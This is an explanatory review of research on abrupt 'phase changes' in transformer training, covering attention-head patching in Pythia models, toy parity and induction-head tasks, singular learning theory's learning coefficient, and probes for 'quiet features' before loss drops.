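A jump that remains after rescoring and repeated runs should have a cause inside the network. Researchers look for this cause by tracking attention heads, weights and internal vectors through training, and they often call what they find a phase change. The term has at least three meanings, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

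### What "phase change" can mean

| Meaning | What it requires | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reorganisation | Part of the network changes within a small fraction of training | Closely spaced checkpoints from one run |
| True discontinuity | The change becomes instantaneous in the limit, as some size grows | Runs at several sizes, with a narrower change at each larger size |
| Bayesian switch | With more data, the most probable weights move from one kind of solution to another | A comparison of the loss and complexity of the two solutions |

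Most language-model researchers use "abrupt change" to mean a fast reorganisation of the network. There is no agreed limit on how long the change may take, so a claim that a change was abrupt should state how many training tokens it took and the length of the whole run.

Physicists usually define an abrupt change more strictly, as a true discontinuity. The density of a finite amount of water changes very steeply at the boiling point, but still continuously. A discontinuity exists only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many molecules, so physicists compare systems of increasing size and check whether the change gets narrower. For a language model, size could mean the context length or the number of parameters, and whether the change counts as abrupt might depend on which of these the researcher varies.

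The Bayesian meaning comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models such as neural networks. Bayesian learning doesn't adjust a single set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability, which depends partly on how well that set fits the data. For a group of similar solutions with loss L and complexity λ, after n training examples, the theory approximates a quantity called the free energy as

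F = nL + λ ln n,

and the group's probability is proportional to e^−F. Suppose a simple solution has L = 1.00 and λ = 10, while a complex one has L = 0.99 and λ = 30. With few examples, the complexity term dominates and the simple solution is far more probable. The balance tips at about 19,800 examples. The complex solution has 0.1% of the probability at 19,000 examples and 99.9% at 20,600, even though every term in the formula changes smoothly.

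Ordinary training follows one set of weights, so it doesn't have to make this switch. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compares the two processes in small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. In one set-up, every known jump during training led to a solution with lower loss and higher complexity, as the formula predicts for a Bayesian switch. The match is only suggestive, because the comparison ignores constant terms and the formula holds only for large n.

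In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll describes Bayesian transitions in simple networks, both first-order and second-order, as in physics. Carroll produced them by changing the process that generated the data. The results show that a small network's most probable weights can switch, but not that such a switch happens during a training run.

### Patching later attention into an earlier network

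In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues asked what changes in a language model when it starts to pass a copying test. They used the Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The prompt was a list of numbers ending in 9, followed by the same list without its last number, and the model had to supply the 9.

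All ten models passed at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and the larger models learned the task earlier on average. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, follows one 410-million-parameter run. The probability the model gave to the right number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose very quickly to about 0.6. Probability is a continuous score, so scoring answers as simply right or wrong did not create this jump.

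To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passed (the later network) with the one before it (the earlier network):

1. They ran the prompt through the later network and saved each head's attention weights.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier network, but made one head use its saved weights from the later network. If S′ stands for those weights and V for the values that the earlier network computed, the head's output became S′V instead of SV.
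3. They let the remaining layers run as usual and recorded how much the probability of the right number rose.
4. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by the size of the rise.
5. They patched the highest-ranked heads together, up to 16 at a time.

They left out heads whose attention to the first token, a common default, had increased at every position.

Patching the attention weights alone recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads recovered more. In the number task, patching two heads was enough to recover most of the gain. One had learned to attend to the previous token and the other to the token to copy. In the earlier checkpoint, both heads spread their attention almost evenly.

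This is good evidence that the earlier network mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The values and all other weights still came from the earlier network, so that network could already use a copied number once its heads attended to the right place. Part of the mechanism must therefore have developed before the jump.

The size of the recovery is less certain. The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure success, which probably inflates the recovery. A stricter test would patch those heads on new prompts and compare the results with patching an equal number of random heads. The model could also have predicted 9 after 8 by ordinary counting instead of copying. The attention patterns suggest copying, but a list of random tokens would separate the two explanations better.

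Baherwani and colleagues checked whether different copying prompts depended on the same heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, they picked the 16 most important heads for each prompt and compared these sets between pairs of prompts. On average, 23% of the heads selected for either prompt were selected for both, compared with 5% expected by chance. The prompts therefore depended on some of the same heads, but the probability jumped at different points in training for different prompts.

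A jump between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, 1,000 updates apart, took at most 0.7% of the 143,000-update run. This supports a fast reorganisation on the scale of Pythia's training, but the checkpoints can't show whether the change took ten updates or nearly a thousand, and a very small training run would fit entirely within that gap. The experiment also doesn't test for a true discontinuity or a Bayesian switch.

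The same researchers trained new 160-million-parameter models to see whether practice on synthetic sequences makes abilities appear earlier, and they tested these models much more often, every ten updates. With four seeds, the practice led models to learn a simple repetition task earlier, even when the practice tokens counted towards the total. In this task, the model completes a second "atten" with "tion". None of the models learned to repeat the number list within 10 billion tokens. A very small training run could therefore easily include the onset of simple repetition but not the onset of this longer copying task.

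### Learning one output at a time

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that does. The model reads 16 cells, each 0 or 1, and predicts 16 new cells. Each new cell depends on three of the old ones and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If x is the column of old cells, the new cells are

y = Ax mod 2,

where each row of the 16 × 16 matrix A contains three ones. If the relevant cells for one output are 1, 0 and 1, their sum is 2 and the output is 0.

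Finding only two of the three cells barely helps the model, because the missing cell flips the answer half the time and leaves the prediction no better than chance. There are 560 ways to choose three cells out of 16, and the model gets little feedback on how close it is until it has nearly the right set.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on this task. Its average loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps. The researchers could see from the loss for each output that one step corresponded to learning one row of A. Between updates 2,500 and 3,000, for example, two heads shifted from attending almost uniformly to attending to the cells named in a single row, and the loss for that output dropped sharply. The order and timing of these drops varied with the seed.

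Learning one of the 16 outputs lowers the average loss by only 0.04 nats, because guessing an output gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a model learned thousands of such rules at different times, the average could look smooth.

Finding the attention pattern was the slow part of learning the task. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct cells from the start of training, the loss fell almost immediately. With eight relevant cells per output instead of three, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 updates, but one with the raised scores learned the task in under 1,000.

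A second task comes closer to testing for a discontinuity. Each new cell depended on a window of three neighbouring cells, and the model had to work out the rule from earlier states. The loss fell smoothly when the state had few cells and more abruptly as the state grew. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 updates unless it had help with attention. This resembles a transition that sharpens with system size. However, the researchers kept the number of tokens per update fixed, so larger states also meant fewer examples per update. They also measured how the plateau lengthened, which doesn't show that the fall itself became narrower.

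Both tasks use attention patterns based on position, while an induction head has to find its target by content. The tasks show how searching for where to attend can cause an abrupt change, but the copying circuit needs a separate explanation.

### Why a circuit can form suddenly

The induction circuit, which finds an earlier match and copies what followed it, has several parts that do little to reduce the loss on their own. Singh and colleagues tested whether the parts' dependence on one another could explain why the circuit forms suddenly. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on short sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two characters with random labels, followed by a repeat of one of the characters, whose label the model had to predict.

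The model first reached 50% accuracy by guessing between the two labels in the sequence. Its accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose to 99.99%. To find out why, the researchers used clamping, which means supplying a working version of one part of the circuit from the start of training and letting the model learn the rest. Unlike patching two finished checkpoints, which shows what differs between them, clamping shows how a missing part affects learning.

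The circuit had three important parts: one carried information forward from the previous token, one matched the query to an earlier item, and one copied the label to the output.

| What the model still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| All three parts | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Matching and copying | A plateau, then a sharper drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
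| Carrying forward and matching | A small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Matching only | Close to a smooth exponential curve |
| Copying only | A smooth exponential curve |

The plateau came from learning dependent parts together. A simplified version of the toy model used by Singh and colleagues shows how this works. Suppose the output is the product of three numbers, abc, and should equal 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

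da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

If all three numbers start at 0.1, then bc is 0.01, and a grows at about a hundredth of the speed it would have if b and c were already 1. As b and c grow, a grows faster, which makes b and c grow faster too. The table shows how long the product takes to reach different levels, with any numbers that aren't being learned fixed at 1.

| Numbers still to learn | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
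|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Two | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Three | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

With three numbers to learn, the product stays below 10% for the first 80% of the time, then climbs to 90% in the remaining 20%. The numbers are improving during the wait. By time 5, each has doubled to 0.2, but the product is only 0.008. Measuring a, b or c would therefore show steady progress while the output had barely changed.

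This example also shows when a fast reorganisation would become a true discontinuity. If the numbers start at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the total time grows from 10 to about 100, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 2, so its share of the total falls from 20% to 2%. The climb becomes instantaneous relative to the wait only in the limit as the starting values approach zero. Any actual run has an S-shaped curve with a measurable width.

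The three parts in Singh and colleagues' model also responded differently to changes in the data. Using more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, and using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the onset of the full ability. This is evidence that the parts are separate, and it suggests that a larger vocabulary could delay copying in a language model. But the experiment used only a few labels, so we can't use it to predict the size of that delay.

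### A proof with three important directions

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues derived part of this process mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their model reads N item-label pairs and must then give the label of one of the items. It has two attention layers with one head each, and a simplified design that keeps each layer's input separate from its output.

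The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of an item vector, or 114,688 weights when D = 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves these weights within a space of only 19 dimensions, whatever the value of D. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, each update uses the average gradient over all possible data, and rotating the data vectors doesn't change how likely they are.

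The argument depends on that last assumption. If rotating the item vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged, it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. The only blocks of weights that no rotation changes are multiples of the identity matrix or of one fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's position, so one number describes each block. The first layer has three such numbers, the second has 12 and the output layer has four. Weights that start with this structure receive gradients with the same structure, so they keep it throughout training.

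In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the label of the matching item, and the third sends that label to the output. Training only these three produced nearly the same loss curve, with the drop slightly earlier. Unlike the restriction to 19 dimensions, which is a theorem, the restriction to three rests on these experiments.

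A second theorem gives the waiting time, assuming that only these three numbers can change, all input vectors are at right angles to one another, and the question always concerns the last pair. The number that controls the output passes one half first, after a time proportional to N. The number for matching passes it next, and the number for attending to the previous item passes it last, both after times proportional to N².

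At the start of training, attention is spread evenly, so the correct label makes up only about 1/N of what reaches the output. This gives the output weights a weak but useful signal. The matching weights depend on two diluted signals, one from each layer, so their gradient is proportional to 1/N². Once the output and matching weights work, the remaining weights get a strong signal and learn quickly.

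Doubling the list should therefore make the wait about four times as long, close to the almost fivefold increase that Zucchet and colleagues found in associative recall. Neither result applies directly to ordinary text.

The proof explains why a fast reorganisation can follow a long wait. It gives the order of magnitude of each waiting time but not how long the drop in loss takes, so it does not establish a true discontinuity. The weights follow the gradient throughout, so the proof doesn't involve a Bayesian switch either.

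### Stages in a three-million-parameter language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for stages of training without deciding in advance which ability to test. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile and tracked its local learning coefficient, an estimate of λ in the free-energy formula.

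The coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. It is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, and high when most changes make the loss worse. More exactly, the nearby weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum form a region, and halving ε shrinks the volume of that region by a factor of about 2^λ.

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the region has a width of 2√ε. Halving ε divides the width by √2, so λ = 1/2. With the flatter loss w⁴, λ is 1/4. A second weight that had no effect on the loss would add nothing to λ, so λ can be small even in a network with many weights.

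Researchers can't measure this volume directly in a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues took many small, noisy steps around each checkpoint and measured how much the loss rose on average. They placed the boundaries between stages where the estimated coefficient briefly stopped rising or falling.

| Updates | Change in loss (nats) | Change in coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
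| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow another |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No major change identified |

These boundaries match separate tests of the model fairly convincingly. At the end of the word-pair stage, for instance, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to the word-pair frequencies. Other seeds produced similar stages.

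However, the stages are not necessarily abrupt. The induction stage lasted 8,500 updates, or 17% of the run. The researchers located the stage boundaries on a logarithmic scale of training time, where every doubling has the same width, and this stage spans exactly one doubling. The results are better evidence for an orderly sequence of changes than for a fast reorganisation.

Even earlier, during the phrase stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit had begun to write to and read from the same directions in the model's internal vectors. At that point, neither their attention patterns nor the model's answers showed any sign of induction.

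The previous-token heads appeared before the induction heads here, whereas Muşat and colleagues proved that attention to the previous item comes last in their synthetic task. The training data probably explains the difference. In ordinary text, attending to the previous token helps predict common phrases, so training favors it even before the model can copy. In the synthetic task, it helps only as part of the circuit.

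*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measured the coefficient separately for each head in the same kind of model. Heads with similar functions had similar curves, and the two induction heads ended with nearly equal values. On program code, one had a clearly higher value, and the two heads developed the ability to use context at different times. A single stage in the whole network can therefore contain several smaller changes.

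Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates have limits. The theory defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training is probably not at one. Nobody knows the true values for a transformer, so the researchers trust the ordering of the estimates more than their size.

### Bayesian switches or ordinary S-curves

Hoogland and colleagues chose the coefficient because of the theory of Bayesian switches, but they treat the theory's link to ordinary training as an analogy. In most of the stages in the table, the loss fell and the complexity rose, which fits the formula. The stage with previous-token heads does not fit, because both fell. According to the formula's two main terms, a solution with lower loss and lower complexity is more probable at any number of examples, so adding examples would not cause a switch. The smaller terms that the formula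 leaves out could matter, but relying on them makes the explanation harder to test.

A simpler reading is that these are ordinary S-shaped curves, produced by components that depend on one another. The model can't learn most three-token phrases until it can use information about position, and it can't form the usual induction circuit until an earlier head passes information forward. Each ability starts slowly, speeds up once its prerequisites are in place, and then levels off. The product of three numbers behaves the same way, even though it involves no competition between Bayesian solutions.

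This reading explains the language model's stages at least as well, and Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments support it directly. An S-curve can describe a real and fairly fast reorganisation, but it is not evidence of a true discontinuity or a Bayesian switch.

The coefficient may still be useful for detecting changes that barely affect the loss. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its context. In two late stages, the coefficient fell by 12 and then by 44, while the loss improved by only 0.07 and 0.05. During these stages, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero, and the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs. A researcher watching only the loss could easily have missed the change, although tests on unusual inputs would also have revealed it.

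### Progress before the score moves

Other experiments have found steady internal change before a sudden improvement. One uses parity, the same odd-or-even rule as in the 16-cell task. The Windows on Theory post shows the error dropping abruptly while the weights on the relevant inputs grew more gradually. Before the drop, the weights already differed between relevant and irrelevant inputs, but not by enough for the model to answer correctly.

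Modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number, is a second example. A small network can memorise its training sums and then, much later, suddenly succeed on sums it has never seen, which is called grokking. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues developed a measure based on the network's weights that improved before this sudden success, so the general solution was already developing while the test score was flat.

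These measures compare the weights with a known solution. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked instead for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and searching a graph. In six of the tasks, the best loss barely improved or fell slowly over a wide range of compute and then dropped steeply. Such drops also appeared within single training runs. No model saw its training data more than once, so the slow phase wasn't memorisation followed by grokking.

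For binary addition, the model read and wrote the units digit first. Naidu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to read the carry from the model's internal vectors. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The first probe could read the carries for the early digits before the loss dropped. They call such information a quiet feature because the network has it before the loss reflects it.

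Binary addition shows clearly how this can happen. If x and y are the two digits in one place and k is the carry, the digit to write is

z = (x + y + k) mod 2.

The digit is the parity of x, y and the carry k. A network that represents k perfectly but can't yet combine it with x and y still has a 50% chance of getting the digit right, so its loss on that digit stays at 0.69 nats. When it learns to combine them, the loss can fall to nearly zero without any sudden change in how well the network represents the carry.

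The researchers then removed the direction that the probe used. If w and b are the probe's weights and constant, they replaced the internal vector v with

v − [(w·v + b) / ‖w‖²] w,

which leaves the probe unable to favour either answer.

| Task and feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-digit addition, carry | almost 0 | 0.031 | almost 0 |
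| 16-digit addition, next input digit | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 32-digit addition, next input digit | almost 0 | 0.789 | 0.00004 |
| 16-digit multiplication, carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Graph search, list of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Most of the features clearly mattered, though one had no effect in the shorter addition task. The addition models in this test had already solved the task, as their initial losses show. The results therefore establish that a finished model uses the carry, but not that it uses the representation the probe found before the drop. It may not, because many quiet features became harder to read again in models trained with the most compute, and those models may have switched to another representation. Removing the feature at every checkpoint of one run, and then letting training continue, would test more directly whether the early version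 helped produce the later ability.

Much of the probing also compares separate models trained with different amounts of compute, which can't show when a change happened within one network. Naidu and colleagues found quiet features within single training runs too, and those results are more relevant to dating an onset.

Gradual and sudden internal changes can occur in the same network. A probe's accuracy at reading the carry might rise gradually over 50 million tokens, while an attention head that uses the carry forms over 2 million. The model's answers would then improve suddenly because the head had been missing. They could also improve suddenly when every component has changed gradually, just as the product of three numbers can rise sharply while each number rises gradually. A single internal measurement can't distinguish these cases.

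### Testing the components in a small run

Someone training a very small model can measure the components of copying separately and plot them together. The plot should include the previous-token score, the induction head's attention to the right position, its contribution to the right answer, and the margin between the right token and plausible wrong ones. If the previous-token score rises over 40 million tokens and the other measures rise together over 3 million, the previous-token component developed gradually before the rest of the mechanism reorganised quickly.

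Patching attention patterns from the later network into the earlier one can then test what the earlier network was missing. The researcher should choose the important heads on one set of prompts, measure how much copying recovers on another, and patch the same number of random heads as a control. Patching the earlier patterns into the later network shows whether the new patterns are also necessary. If the later patterns don't restore copying in the earlier network, other weights must have changed as well, and the researcher can patch the values or the MLPs next.

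Clamping is more work because it requires new training runs. For example, if the previous-token head is the slow part, giving a model a working one from the start should make the onset earlier. If the onset hardly moves, the slow part is more likely to be matching or copying. The comparison needs several seeds, since variation between runs could otherwise look like an effect of the clamp.
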